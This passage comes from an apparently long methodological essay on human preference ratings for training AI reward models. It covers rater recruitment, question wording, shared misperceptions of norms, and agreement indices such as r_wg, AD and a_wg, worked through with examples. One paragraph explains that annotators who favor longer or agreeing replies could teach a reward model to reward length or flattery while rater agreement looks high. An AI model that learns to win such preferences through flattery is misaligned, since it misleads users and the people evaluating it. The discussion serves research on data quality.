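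Recruitment can therefore change a model's behavior, though the effect in this experiment was small. It is less clear that the models learned different values, because in each comparison the group that had judged the replies more harshly produced the model that scored better. The difference may only reflect how strict the raters were. The scores also came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, so a better score means only that GPT-4o-mini rated the model as less toxic or more emotionally aware.

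Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, a reliability index on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group. A model trained on liberal feedback has therefore learned from liberals who often disagreed. How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority votes, a difference more than twice as large as the one between women's and men's feedback. Training only on replies that all raters scored identically reduced it by just 0.039. But raters disagreed on 85 percent of the replies, so this filter discards most of the data, which may explain part of the smaller reduction.

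### Planning who rates the same items

To measure agreement within a group, a developer needs several members of that group to rate the same items. Ali and colleagues had 138 Black participants, but each rated only 5 replies from a set of 1,761. With random assignment, only about 100 replies would have had two or more Black raters, so the alpha for that group was probably calculated from a small part of the dataset.

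In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose 20 Malaysians to cover the country's main ethnic groups and a wide range of ages. They assigned three people at random to each prompt and asked whether each of three replies was acceptable. If the 20 had come in equal numbers from four ethnic groups, all three raters would have belonged to the same group on about 4 of the 107 prompts. Such a design can't show whether, say, Malaysian Chinese raters agree among themselves about a particular reply.

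Three raters are also too few to distinguish shared judgment from chance. Chua and colleagues report that on 79 percent of prompts, two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three raters, and they argue that a reward favoring a single winner would discard this "hidden consensus". But their raters accepted 65 percent of all replies, and raters accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80 percent of prompts. Chua and colleagues may well be right that several replies can be acceptable, and raters' written reasons support them in some cases, but the 79 percent figure is not evidence that the raters agreed.

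In *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, three annotators from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria rated comments from their own country. The researchers acknowledge that their panels are too small to attribute disagreement to demographic characteristics. They also can't compare the countries directly, because each panel rated different comments. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about attempts to influence teenagers, is more useful for comparing groups, with five annotators from each of five groups: teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts. Community Alignment includes more than 2,500 sets of replies that at least ten people judged.

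How many raters each group needs per item is still unsettled, and *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) calls it a critical open question. If 70 percent of a group would approve of a reply, an estimate from five randomly chosen members will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, and an estimate from 20 by about 10. Five raters therefore give little information about how the group would judge a single reply, though their ratings of a hundred similar replies may show how it tends to judge that kind of reply.

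When several raters judge the same item, fewer judgments are left for new items, but this overlap doesn't have to cover the whole dataset. Suppose a developer hires 20 raters from each of two groups and can afford 150 judgments per rater, or 6,000 in all.

| Use of each rater's 150 judgments | Judgments in total | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 60 items that all 40 raters judge | 2,400 | Agreement within each group, and differences between the groups on identical material |
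| 10 of those items again, some days later | 400 | Whether raters give the same answer twice |
| 80 items that nobody else judges | 3,200 | More variety for training the reward model |

The developer ends up with 3,260 different items instead of 6,000, but can tell a divided group from a group of inconsistent individuals. Without repeated items, a rater who answers at random looks the same as one who sincerely disagrees with everyone else. The developer should choose the shared items at random from the full set, since agreement on 60 easy items would be weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

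### Asking about the rater or the rater's community

Raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. A religious rater who sees four secular replies will still pick one, and the data will record a secular preference. Zhang and colleagues offered people replies written to reflect different values and found that preferences varied widely within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When they drew four replies from a model, as researchers might to build a comparison, at least one reflected traditional values only about 15 percent of the time. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent.

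Developers can ask raters for their own judgment ("Do you find this reply acceptable?") or for an estimate of other people's judgments ("Would most people in your community find this reply acceptable?"). These wordings correspond to Chan's direct consensus and referent-shift models, respectively, and switching between them changes what the ratings measure.

van Mierlo, Vermunt and Rutte (2009), in *Composing group-level constructs from individual-level survey data*, developed a method for checking how far apart two such measures are, and tried it on questions about job design. *Can You Aggregate Individual-Level Data?*, a summary by the Human Capital Analytics Group at CBS, a business school in Copenhagen, gives a pair of examples: "Do your work activities require creativity?" and "Is creativity required in your team's work activities?" The analysis used factor analysis, which groups together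 questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Questions about the employee's own work formed one group and questions about the team's work another, so the two wordings measured different things.

A developer could borrow part of this method by asking some raters both the personal and the community question about the same replies. If the two sets of answers are only weakly related, raters are distinguishing their own views from their community's. If the answers are almost identical, the community question may add nothing, perhaps because raters assume everybody thinks as they do.

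Asking people about their group instead of themselves doesn't always make them agree more, even though they are then all describing the same thing. Klein, Conn and colleagues (2001), in *Is everyone in agreement?*, found that group wording increased agreement when employees described their work environment but reduced it when they evaluated that environment. It also produced larger differences between groups. A question about what a community finds acceptable is hard to classify because it asks for a description of other people's evaluations, so a developer should test both wordings before assuming that either will produce more agreement.

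The same study found that demographic variety made no significant difference to agreement, but that groups agreed more when their members interacted more and depended on one another's work. Annotators who never meet lack those sources of agreement. Reviews have routinely found substantial disagreement even within real teams on questions about the team, as Schmidt, Dunlop and O'Neill (2024) note in *Identifying the structure of within‐team variance in ratings of team constructs*.

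Which wording is more useful depends on what the developer wants to predict. Wallace et al. combined 58 samples of work groups and compared how well climate, measured with each wording, correlated with various outcomes. For climates concerned with how the firm treats its employees, the average correlations were:

| Outcome | Questions about the individual | Questions about the group |
|---|---|---|
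| Job performance | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Job attitudes, such as satisfaction | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Customer service | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The customer service figures are too uncertain to show a difference, although the article's abstract reports one. For the other outcomes, Wallace et al. suggest that people answer questions about themselves more emotionally and questions about the group more analytically. Emotional answers would then predict attitudes better, and analytical answers would predict performance better. But the correlation with attitudes could be higher simply because an employee who says "I am treated well here" and "I am satisfied with my job" is describing their own experience both times.

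Matching the wording of the measure to that of the outcome also seemed to help. The correlation between climate and performance was 0.43 when both sets of questions were about the group, compared with 0.30 when only the climate questions were. By analogy, a developer who wants to know whether users will personally like a reply should ask raters what they like. One who wants to know whether a reply would cause a public scandal in Kenya might do better to ask Kenyans how others would react. But correlations between workplace surveys and job performance are at most weak evidence about how to question chatbot raters.

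### How well can raters predict other people's judgments?

Researchers can check answers to questions about a community, which gives these questions an advantage over questions about a team's atmosphere. They can ask one set of people what share of a group would object to a comment, ask members of that group whether they object, and compare the two shares.

Pandita and colleagues analyzed ratings of comments on American cable news videos. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether each comment offended them and predicted whether it would offend people with other political loyalties. Independents predicted both parties' reactions better than the parties predicted each other's. Republicans agreed with each other more when predicting others' reactions than when reporting their own. Democrats predicting Republican reactions had a reliability of 0.172 among themselves, but only 0.127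 with actual Republicans. These figures are low, few of the differences were statistically significant, and Republicans barely agreed among themselves (0.139), which made them hard to predict. Still, raters can agree with each other more than with the people they are describing.

Pandita and colleagues suggest that a project with little money might hire somewhat more Independents, since their judgments resemble those of other groups. They warn against this where comments may contain coded insults that most people outside the targeted group would miss. Insiders had a modest advantage in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), where annotators who shared demographic characteristics with a post's author identified a median of 60 percent of the emotions the author had reported, compared with 56 percent for other annotators.

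*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger standard of comparison. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 members of a target group had said whether they personally found it toxic. Different people estimated what percentage of that group would find it toxic. Their estimates were consistently too low, and were less accurate for groups other than their own.

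Amin and colleagues divide the average squared error of a set of predictions into three parts:

error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Here b is the raters' shared bias, V is how much individual predictions vary around their average, c is the correlation between different raters' errors, and k is the number of raters. Only the last part shrinks as the developer adds raters, since averaging does not remove errors that raters share.

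Suppose 70 percent of the group would object to the comment, and raters guess 10 percentage points too low on average. Individual guesses typically vary by 20 points, and the correlation between errors is 0.2. The table compares the raters' predictions with a poll of randomly chosen group members.

| Number of raters | Typical error when members give their own judgment | Typical error when raters predict the share |
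|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 22 points |
| 5 | 20 points | 16 points |
| 25 | 9 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 14 points |

With fewer than about ten raters per item, asking them to predict the group's views is more accurate. With more raters, it is better to ask about their own views. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the pattern is general. One person's yes or no gives little information about a percentage, while a prediction can draw on everything the rater believes about the group, right or wrong. It also matters that raters estimate a percentage, because if they only say whether "most people" would object, 51 percent and 95 percent produce the same answer.

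The same reasoning applies to predictions from AI. Amin and colleagues found that one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own judgments, and more accurate than one person's prediction. They would still rely on people for small or unusual groups, and when taking part matters in itself. For example, if a developer has promised a community a say, predicting the community's vote doesn't keep that promise.

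### When people share a mistaken belief about a norm

A serious objection to asking raters about their community is that they may agree about a norm and be wrong. Suppose 30 of 40 raters privately think a chatbot should discuss contraception with teenagers, but 36 of the 40 believe most people in their country would object. The community question then produces 90 percent agreement, and a chatbot trained on those answers will refuse to discuss the subject because of a majority that may not exist. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last a long time because people who expect disapproval keep quiet.

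The formula from Amin and colleagues shows that raters can agree closely and still be wrong. If their guesses average 20 points too low but vary by only 3 points, they agree almost perfectly despite the error. Raters' own opinions can also bias their guesses. Pandita and colleagues cite research suggesting that people overestimate how many of their peers share their views, so a pool with too many young raters may skew the estimate of the whole community's views toward those of young people.

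Asking raters what their community accepts can be useful because beliefs about norms affect behavior. If most people expect a joke to cause offense, they may avoid repeating it and apologize when someone else does, whatever they privately think. That expectation could matter more than private opinion to a developer deciding what its chatbot may say in a shared classroom. This defense of the question works as long as the developer describes the result as what people believe their community accepts, not as the community's values.

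A developer can test how well raters know their community's views by asking a representative sample for their own judgments and asking other members of the same community to estimate the result. If 75 percent of the sample accept a reply and the average estimate is 30 percent, the raters who made the estimates have underestimated acceptance by an average of 45 percentage points.

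## Measuring agreement within a group

Once several raters have scored the same reply, a developer can calculate how closely their scores agree. Organizational researchers have several indices for this, each designed to fix a problem with an earlier one. Suppose three groups of ten raters score a reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Score | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
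| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Groups Y and Z have the same mean rating, but everyone in Z is within one point of it and everyone in Y is two points away. Ratings in X are as close together as those in Z, but around a different mean. A useful index of agreement should show less agreement in Y than in X or Z.

### From variance to r_wg

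Variance is the usual measure of spread. To compute it, the developer subtracts the mean from each score, squares the differences, adds them up, and divides by one less than the number of raters. In group X, four raters are one point from the mean and the others are on it, so the sample variance is 4/9, or 0.44. Group Z has the same variance. In group Y, all ten raters are two points from the mean, so the variance is 40/9, or 4.44.

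A variance of 0.44 would be tiny on a 100-point scale, so we need a standard to compare it with. In 1970 R. H. Finn proposed comparing the observed variance with the variance that random answers would produce. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, built r_wg on this idea. They treat each rating as something all the raters perceive plus the individual rater's random error. Without error, everybody would give the same score and the variance would be zero. If the ratings were only error, every answer would be equally likely, which is called the uniform null distribution.

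On a five-point scale, the answers 1 to 5 have squared distances from the midpoint of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. For a scale with A options numbered from 1, the average squared score is (A + 1)(2A + 1)/6 and the mean is (A + 1)/2. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean:

σ² = (A + 1)(2A + 1)/6 − (A + 1)²/4 = (A² − 1)/12

The index is then one minus the observed variance, s², as a share of this random variance:

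r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Groups X and Z each get 1 − 0.44/2 = 0.78, and group Y gets 1 − 4.44/2 = −1.22. A value of 1 means all the scores are identical, and 0 means they are as spread out as random answers. For groups X and Z, 0.78 means the variance of their scores is 78 percent smaller than random answers would produce, not that 78 percent of the raters agree.

The result depends on the length of the scale. With the same scores, group X would have an r_wg of 0.89 on a seven-point scale and 0.93 on a nine-point scale. James and colleagues warn researchers against adding answer options just to raise the index.

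Frank Schmidt and John Hunter objected in 1989 that r_wg did not fit the classical theory of reliability, and proposed reporting the standard deviation and the standard error of the mean instead. Kozlowski and Hattrup replied in 1992 that this critique had not clearly separated agreement from consistency, and in 1993 James, Demaree and Wolf rederived r_wg explicitly as a measure of agreement. The standard error measures how precisely the ratings estimate the mean, rather than how much the raters agree. In group Y it is 0.67 points. With 1,000 raters split in the same way, it would be 0.06, although they would be just as divided.

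### Several questions about one quality

Researchers often measure one quality with several similar questions. A developer might ask whether a reply is warm, whether it is kind and whether it shows concern, then average each rater's three answers. Averaging cancels some of the random error in each answer, so the averages should agree more closely than the answers to any one question. James and colleagues extended the index to J questions with this formula, in which s̄² is the average of the questions' variances:

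r_wg(J) = J(1 − s̄²/σ²) / [J(1 − s̄²/σ²) + s̄²/σ²]

Their invented example shows why they wanted a new index. Ten judges rate one target on six similar questions, using only 4s and 5s on a five-point scale. The judges plainly agree, but the average correlation between them is −0.11 and an intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability, is 0.09. Both statistics depend on differences between the questions' scores, and here the questions all received nearly the same score. The percentage of exact matches is only 45 because it counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. The new index, r_wg(J), is 0.97 because the average variance is only 0.275.

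The formula assumes that the questions are interchangeable measures of one thing. A hundred different prompts are not, so a developer shouldn't treat them as a hundred questions. Even with suitable questions, r_wg(J) rises as their number increases. Michael Lindell and colleagues proposed r*_wg(J), which puts the average variance into the single-question formula. For the ten judges it is 0.86 instead of 0.97, and adding more questions with the same variance would not change it.

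Researchers also calculate the Lindell index with a different denominator, the largest variance the scale allows. On a five-point scale this is 4, which occurs when half of a large group answers 1 and half answers 5. Random answers then score 0.5 instead of 0, so scores from annotation projects that use different denominators are not directly comparable. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 among people rating generated text, measured against the maximum variance. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) reports between 0.449 and 0.605 on four questions about contributions to a discussion, measured against the uniform null. On a five-point scale, a score of 0.84 against the maximum variance is equivalent to 0.68 against the uniform null. The annotators in the first project may still have agreed more, but the difference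 is much smaller than the one between the published figures.

### Average deviation and a correction for the mean

All these versions require a researcher to choose a standard of comparison. Michael Burke and colleagues avoided the choice with the average deviation index, AD, which is the average distance between the raters' scores and their mean:

AD = (sum of each score's distance from the mean)/k

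Here k is the number of raters. In groups X and Z, four raters are one point away from the mean and six are at the mean, so AD is 0.4. In group Y it is 2.0. Unlike r_wg, AD is in the units of the scale, so an AD of 0.4 means that raters were on average 0.4 points from their mean. But AD values from scales of different lengths are hard to compare, because 0.4 points is close agreement on a five-point scale and even closer agreement on a nine-point scale.

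Brown and Hauenstein worried about another problem. When the mean is near an end of the scale, the scores have less room to vary, and r_wg tends to be high for that reason alone. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, reports that they found a correlation of 0.63 between groups' mean ratings and r_wg(J). Their index, a_wg, compares the observed variance with the largest variance possible for a group with that mean. If M is the mean, and H and L are the highest and lowest scores on the scale, then

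maximum variance = [(H + L)M − M² − HL] × k/(k − 1)

a_wg = 1 − 2s²/(maximum variance)

A large group with a mean of 4 has the most spread when three-quarters of its raters answer 5 and a quarter answer 1. The maximum variance, given by the expression in square brackets, is then 3, or 3.33 after adjusting for ten raters. Group X's a_wg is therefore 1 − 0.89/3.33 = 0.73. At a mean of 3, the maximum variance for ten raters is 4.44, so group Z gets 0.80 and group Y gets −1.00. Groups X and Z have the same variance, but X's a_wg is slightly lower because its mean leaves less room for disagreement. Brown and Hauenstein included the 2 in the formula only so that a_wg would run from −1 to 1.

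The indices treat a single dissenter differently, as the medication reply discussed earlier shows. Nine annotators rated it 5 for safety, and a pharmacist rated it 1.

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z | Nine 5s and one 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Sample variance | 0.44 | 4.44 | 0.44 | 1.60 |
| r_wg | 0.78 | −1.22 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| AD | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| a_wg | 0.73 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

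The medication raters have an a_wg of −1.00, which indicates as much disagreement as in group Y. This is correct, because ten scores with a mean of 4.6 cannot be more spread out than nine 5s and a 1. But a developer who saw only the −1.00 might think the group was evenly split. Researchers can also calculate AD around the median to reduce the influence of unusual raters. For the medication reply that gives 0.4, the same as for group X, so the index no longer reveals the pharmacist's warning. With ten raters, it is easy to check the individual scores.

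O'Neill notes two limits on a_wg. It needs at least four raters on a five-point scale, one fewer than the number of answer options. It also has no clear meaning when the mean rating is very close to either end of the scale. With ten raters on a five-point scale, the mean must be between 1.4 and 4.6, and the medication reply's mean is just inside that range.

### What resetting negative values hides

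Group Y's r_wg of −1.22 is hard to interpret as a proportion of variance because it is negative. James and colleagues recommended replacing a negative value with zero when the observed variance exceeds that of the uniform null. They wrote that variances this large reflect "serious degrees of disagreement", but the replacement removes that information.

Suppose another group of ten gives two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and two 5s. Its r_wg is −0.11. Resetting negative values to 0 gives this group and group Y the same value, even though this group's opinions are scattered and Y consists of two opposed camps. Lindell and colleagues would keep the negative values, because a strongly negative one shows that raters have gathered at the two ends of the scale. *RWG*, a function for the statistical language R, keeps them unless the user asks for zeros. A developer who finds a group like Y may want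 to split it, but that is a separate decision.

Resetting also raises averages. The r_wg values for groups X, Y and Z average 0.11, but changing Y's to zero first raises the average to 0.52. *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001) found the same upward bias in simulations, although it was negligible when true agreement was high. Resetting therefore distorts averages most when agreement is low, which is when a developer most needs to notice disagreement.

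The multi-question formula can even produce values above 1. If group Y answered five similar questions with the same split each time, r_wg(J) would be 1.57, and with two questions it would be 11. The results are positive because the numerator and denominator are both negative. The convention is to reset these values to zero too. Software that capped them at 1 instead would report perfect agreement in a group that is about as divided as possible.

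A negative r_wg is good evidence of opposed camps, but in many divided groups r_wg is only slightly negative or not negative at all. The two pools of 30 raters described earlier both have an r_wg of −0.03, although one is scattered evenly and the other is divided into two camps. Many raters in the divided pool chose 2 or 4, which keeps its variance down.

The size of a negative value also depends on the number of raters. Two raters who answer 1 and 5 have an r_wg of −3, while a thousand raters split evenly between 1 and 5 have an r_wg of almost exactly −1. The values differ because r_wg compares a sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of raters, with a theoretical variance, which does not. *The ad Coefficient* points out that this mismatch can make even the maximum-variance version negative, as it does for group Y (−0.11). O'Neill counts the mismatch against r_wg, but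 using the sample variance also has the advantage that r_wg averages zero when raters answer at random, whatever the size of the group.

### Agreement on pairwise choices

Developers mostly collect comparisons, and r_wg works for these as well. Score a vote for one reply as 1 and a vote for the other as 2. With two options, the variance of the uniform null is (4 − 1)/12, or 0.25. If a share p of the raters chooses the more popular reply, the population variance, which divides by the number of raters, is p(1 − p). So

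r_wg = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

| Majority share | r_wg |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 |
| 60 percent | 0.04 |
| 70 percent | 0.16 |
| 80 percent | 0.36 |
| 90 percent | 0.64 |
| 100 percent | 1 |

When 70 percent of a large group prefers one of two options, that is weak evidence of a shared preference. Two members picked at random would agree about 58 percent of the time, which is only 16 percent of the way from the 50 percent expected under an even split to the 100 percent expected under unanimity.

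The sample variance gives a slightly different answer, with a simple meaning. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer the warm reply to the panicking user and three prefer the blunt one. Ten people form 45 pairs. In 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs the two people disagree, and in the other 24, or 53.3 percent, they agree. For votes scored 1 and 2, the sample variance always equals half the share of pairs that disagree. If P is the share that agree, then

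r_wg = 1 − [(1 − P)/2]/0.25 = 2P − 1

For the ten annotators this is 0.07. The sample version is better for small groups. If two raters choose their ratings by coin toss, they agree half the time. The population version gives them 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't, so it averages 0.5 even though their ratings are unrelated. The sample version gives them 1 and −1, which average zero.

The quantity 2P − 1 has been in use under another name since 1954. It is the two-category case of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, which for n categories is

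S = (nP − 1)/(n − 1)

*The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (Warrens, 2012) lists several later reinventions of S, including the free-marginal kappa. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time, which gives an S of 0.46, and the separate group agreed 77 percent of the time, which gives 0.54.

With only two raters per comparison, resetting negative values to 0 would cancel the correction for chance. Each comparison's r_wg is 1 if the raters agree and −1 if they disagree. If they agree on 73 percent of comparisons, the average is 0.46. Changing every −1 to 0 raises the average to 0.73, which is the raw agreement rate. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judge, so r_wg is undefined for them.

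The two indices give different results when there are more than two options, because S ignores how far apart the answers are. On the five-point scores, S is 0.22 for group X and 0.31 for group Y. Y has the higher S even though it is the most divided group, because its raters use only two of the five scores and so match each other exactly more often. S therefore suits unordered categories, such as types of harm, better than it suits ratings.

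Even an unused option changes the agreement scores. Suppose a developer adds "equally good" between the two choices and nobody picks it. With 73 percent of pairs agreeing, S rises from 0.46 to 0.60 because random answers would now match less often. But r_wg falls to 0.19 because the raters now appear to have avoided the middle of a three-point scale. Warrens reports that critics of S have long complained about unused categories, though at least one statistician considers the complaint misguided.

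Merging options can also raise measured agreement. Suppose ten raters use a scale with two options favoring each reply. All ten prefer reply A, but five say it is much better and five say slightly better. Their S is 0.26, but it rises to 1 if the developer merges the answers into wins and losses. Both figures are correct because the raters agree about which reply is better but disagree about how much better it is.

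When raters split evenly on a comparison, r_wg can't show whether they form two groups that consistently disagree. With five raters on each side, r_wg is −0.11, and it approaches zero as the number of raters grows. Zero is also the average r_wg when raters choose by coin toss.

### When a shared bias looks like agreement

Each r_wg in the examples so far assumes that raters with no shared view would choose every option equally often. This is doubtful, because people who share no opinion of a reply may still share habits of answering. They may avoid the bottom of the scale to be polite, or choose the middle because the question is unclear. Their scores will then be similar for reasons that have little to do with the reply.

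James and colleagues proposed replacing the uniform null with a distribution that includes the suspected bias. They gave several examples for a five-point scale, and using these greatly changes the result for group X.

| Assumed pattern when raters share no view | Percent answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Null variance | r_wg for group X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| Slight leniency | 5, 15, 20, 35, 25 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
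| Preference for the middle | 11, 22, 33, 22, 11 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Moderate leniency | 0, 10, 15, 40, 35 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Strong leniency | 0, 0, 10, 40, 50 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

The last null distribution has the same variance as group X's scores. If the raters were as lenient as that distribution implies, leniency alone would explain how close their scores are, so the scores would not be evidence of agreement.

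Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which row is right. Ten people may answer 3, 4 or 5 because the reply is good or because they dislike giving low scores. James and colleagues therefore tell researchers not to choose a null distribution from the shape of the data, and to look for other evidence of bias. Their suggestions include comparing the ratings with an objective measure or with experts' ratings, and giving people an answer scale with no question attached. If several null distributions remain plausible, they recommend reporting the lowest and highest r_wg.

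Researchers seldom follow this advice. Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, examined 440 calculations of r_wg in 111 organizational studies. In 75.9 percent of them, the researchers did not name the null distribution they used, and those who did usually used the uniform one. Yet about two-thirds of the calculations came from studies with at least one feature likely to bias the ratings, such as employees judging their superiors. Of the calculations with such a feature that exceeded the usual cutoff of 0.70, 33.8 percent would have fallen below it with a slightly lenient null and 80.4 percent with a strongly lenient one. These percentages assume that researchers who did not name a null used the uniform one. Meyer and colleagues call high values caused by bias "meaningless agreement". They also see a conflict of interest, because researchers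 who want to show agreement choose the null themselves.

An AI developer has the same conflict, and pairwise choices do not remove the problem. Suppose annotators are in a hurry and choose the longer reply 80 percent of the time, whatever it says. Two such annotators will agree on 68 percent of comparisons: both choose the longer reply 64 percent of the time and the shorter one 4 percent. Their S is 0.36, although they share no view about the content. If a developer then observes 73 percent agreement, the usual S of 0.46 is too generous. Measured against the 68 percent that length alone would produce, the index is

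(0.73 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.16

r_wg gives the same answer if the developer replaces the null variance of 0.25 with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The calculation would also be the same for annotators who favored replies that agree with the user's opinion. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to give higher scores for length or flattery, and the high agreement between annotators would make it look as if the model had learned a shared value.

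Better-known indices do not automatically solve this. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (1986) explains that S, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi all correct for chance but define it differently. S assumes random raters use all the categories equally often, while kappa estimates chance from how often each rater used each category. *Counting on Consensus* (Joseph James, 2026), a guide for researchers who annotate text, says S is rarely used and is unsuitable when labels are unbalanced. But if a developer shows the longer reply on the left half the time and records votes as "left" or "right", annotators who favor length will use both labels equally often, and kappa will be 0.46, the same as S. Kappa falls to 0.16 only if the developer records the votes as "longer" or "shorter". The developer has to suspect a particular bias before any of these indices can correct for it.

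It is also debatable whether a preference for length is a bias. Meyer and colleagues define bias as a departure from what the rater perceives, and they warn against correcting for real features of the target. If managers rate chief executives as charismatic because charismatic people tend to become chief executives, that is no reason to use a null distribution that assumes leniency. Similarly, if longer replies are usually more complete and annotators want complete answers, choosing the longer reply expresses their preference, and an index of 0.16 understates how much they agree. When the choice is a matter of taste, the only check on it may be the same person's more careful judgment.

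A developer can test whether length explains the annotators' agreement by giving them some pairs of equal length and others in which one reply is a padded version of the other. If they agree just as often on the pairs of equal length, length does not explain their agreement. If most choose the padded replies, but change their minds when asked to reread both slowly, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

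## Choosing a cutoff for agreement

A developer who has calculated r_wg for a set of annotators still has to decide whether the value is high enough to say that they share a view. Organizational researchers usually use a cutoff of 0.70, though there is little justification for it. If r_wg reaches 0.70, they average the ratings and treat the average as a property of the group.

### Where 0.70 came from

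Many researchers credit the 0.70 cutoff to the article in which James, Demaree and Wolf introduced r_wg. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) found that the article never mentions this cutoff. Of 79 articles that cited James, Demaree and Wolf in connection with r_wg between 2000 and 2004, 12 named their article as the cutoff's source.

Lance and colleagues traced the number to two other sources. In a 1990 article on personality and mood in groups, Jennifer George reported a personal communication of February 4, 1987, apparently a telephone call, in which James suggested that a value of 0.7 or more was necessary. James also used 0.70 in examples in a 1988 chapter but did not explicitly recommend it there. Lance and colleagues could not find any publication that cited the chapter.

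George added that Jum Nunnally's 1978 text on measurement gave the same figure, 0.70, for reliability. The comparison was natural then, because James and his colleagues still called r_wg a measure of reliability. But Nunnally accepted 0.70 only for the early stages of research, where settling for modest reliability saves time and effort. He considered 0.80 adequate for basic research, and wanted at least 0.90 where important decisions depend on a person's exact score.

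Even a correct reading of Nunnally would not help in choosing a cutoff for agreement, because he wrote about reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things being measured. Agreement, as r_wg measures it, depends on how much raters' scores for the same thing vary compared with random answers. Suppose raters score replies from 1 to 5 and r_wg is 0.70 for every reply. Random answers would have a variance of 2, so the scores for each reply have a variance of 0.6. If the replies' true averages have a variance of 1.4, a single rater's scores have a reliability of 1.4/(1.4 + 0.6) = 0.70. If the averages have a variance of only 0.1, the reliability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, even though the raters agree just as well. Nunnally worried that random error would weaken correlations and distort individual scores, and neither concern is a basis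 for deciding how alike people's answers must be before they count as sharing a value.

Researchers also apply the cutoff in different ways. According to Lance and colleagues, some require the average r_wg across groups to reach 0.70, some require a certain percentage of groups to reach it, and others keep only the groups that do. If half the groups in a study have an r_wg of 0.95 and half have 0.45, the average is 0.70, although half the groups fall well short.

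### Cutoffs for the other indices

In 2008, LeBreton and Senter replaced the single cutoff with five bands. As O'Neill reports them, values up to 0.30 show a lack of agreement, 0.31 to 0.50 weak agreement, 0.51 to 0.70 moderate, 0.71 to 0.90 strong, and anything higher very strong. LeBreton and Senter wanted researchers to demand more agreement when a decision will strongly affect people, and thought researchers might expect less from a newly developed measure.

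They proposed the same bands for every version of r_wg and every null distribution, so the same ratings can count as moderate or weak agreement depending on which ones a researcher uses. On a five-point scale, for example, a value of 0.70 measured against the maximum variance is equivalent to 0.40 against the uniform null. Researchers therefore have an incentive to report the version that gives the higher value. In *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, a study of clinics, all seven survey scales passed 0.70 with the uniform null, at 0.73 to 0.91. With a slightly skewed null, the values dropped to between 0.53 and 0.76, and two scales fell below 0.70.

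Burke and Dunlap proposed that raters agree well enough if their average deviation index, AD, is no more than A/6, where A is the number of answer options. On a five-point scale the limit is 0.83. They assumed that reliability should exceed 0.70 and that raters with no shared view would choose each option equally often, so their rule is a version of the 0.70 cutoff. An r_wg of 0.70 requires a variance of 30 percent of (A² − 1)/12, or (A² − 1)/40, whose square root is a little under A/6. But the AD rule is more lenient, because the average deviation is never larger than the standard deviation and is usually smaller. A group exactly at the AD limit on a five-point scale has an r_wg of at most 0.65. Burke and his colleagues had earlier suggested a limit of 1.0 for both five-point and seven-point scales, which is looser than A/6 on the shorter scale and stricter on the longer one.

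Brown and Hauenstein set stricter labels for a_wg: below 0.60 is unacceptable, 0.60 to 0.69 is weak, 0.70 to 0.79 is moderate, and anything higher is strong. Using these labels means assuming that a group's spread should be judged against the largest spread possible at its mean. When the mean is in the middle of the scale, a_wg and r_wg are nearly equal, yet a value of 0.55 is "unacceptable" under these labels and "moderate" under the less strict ones.

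Different indices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings, as with the medication reply that nine annotators rated 5 for safety and a pharmacist rated 1. Its AD of 0.72 passes the A/6 rule, but its r_wg of 0.20 indicates a lack of agreement, and its a_wg of −1.00 is the lowest possible value. A developer who chose the index after seeing the ratings could report whichever conclusion was convenient.

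### What the cutoffs require of pairwise choices

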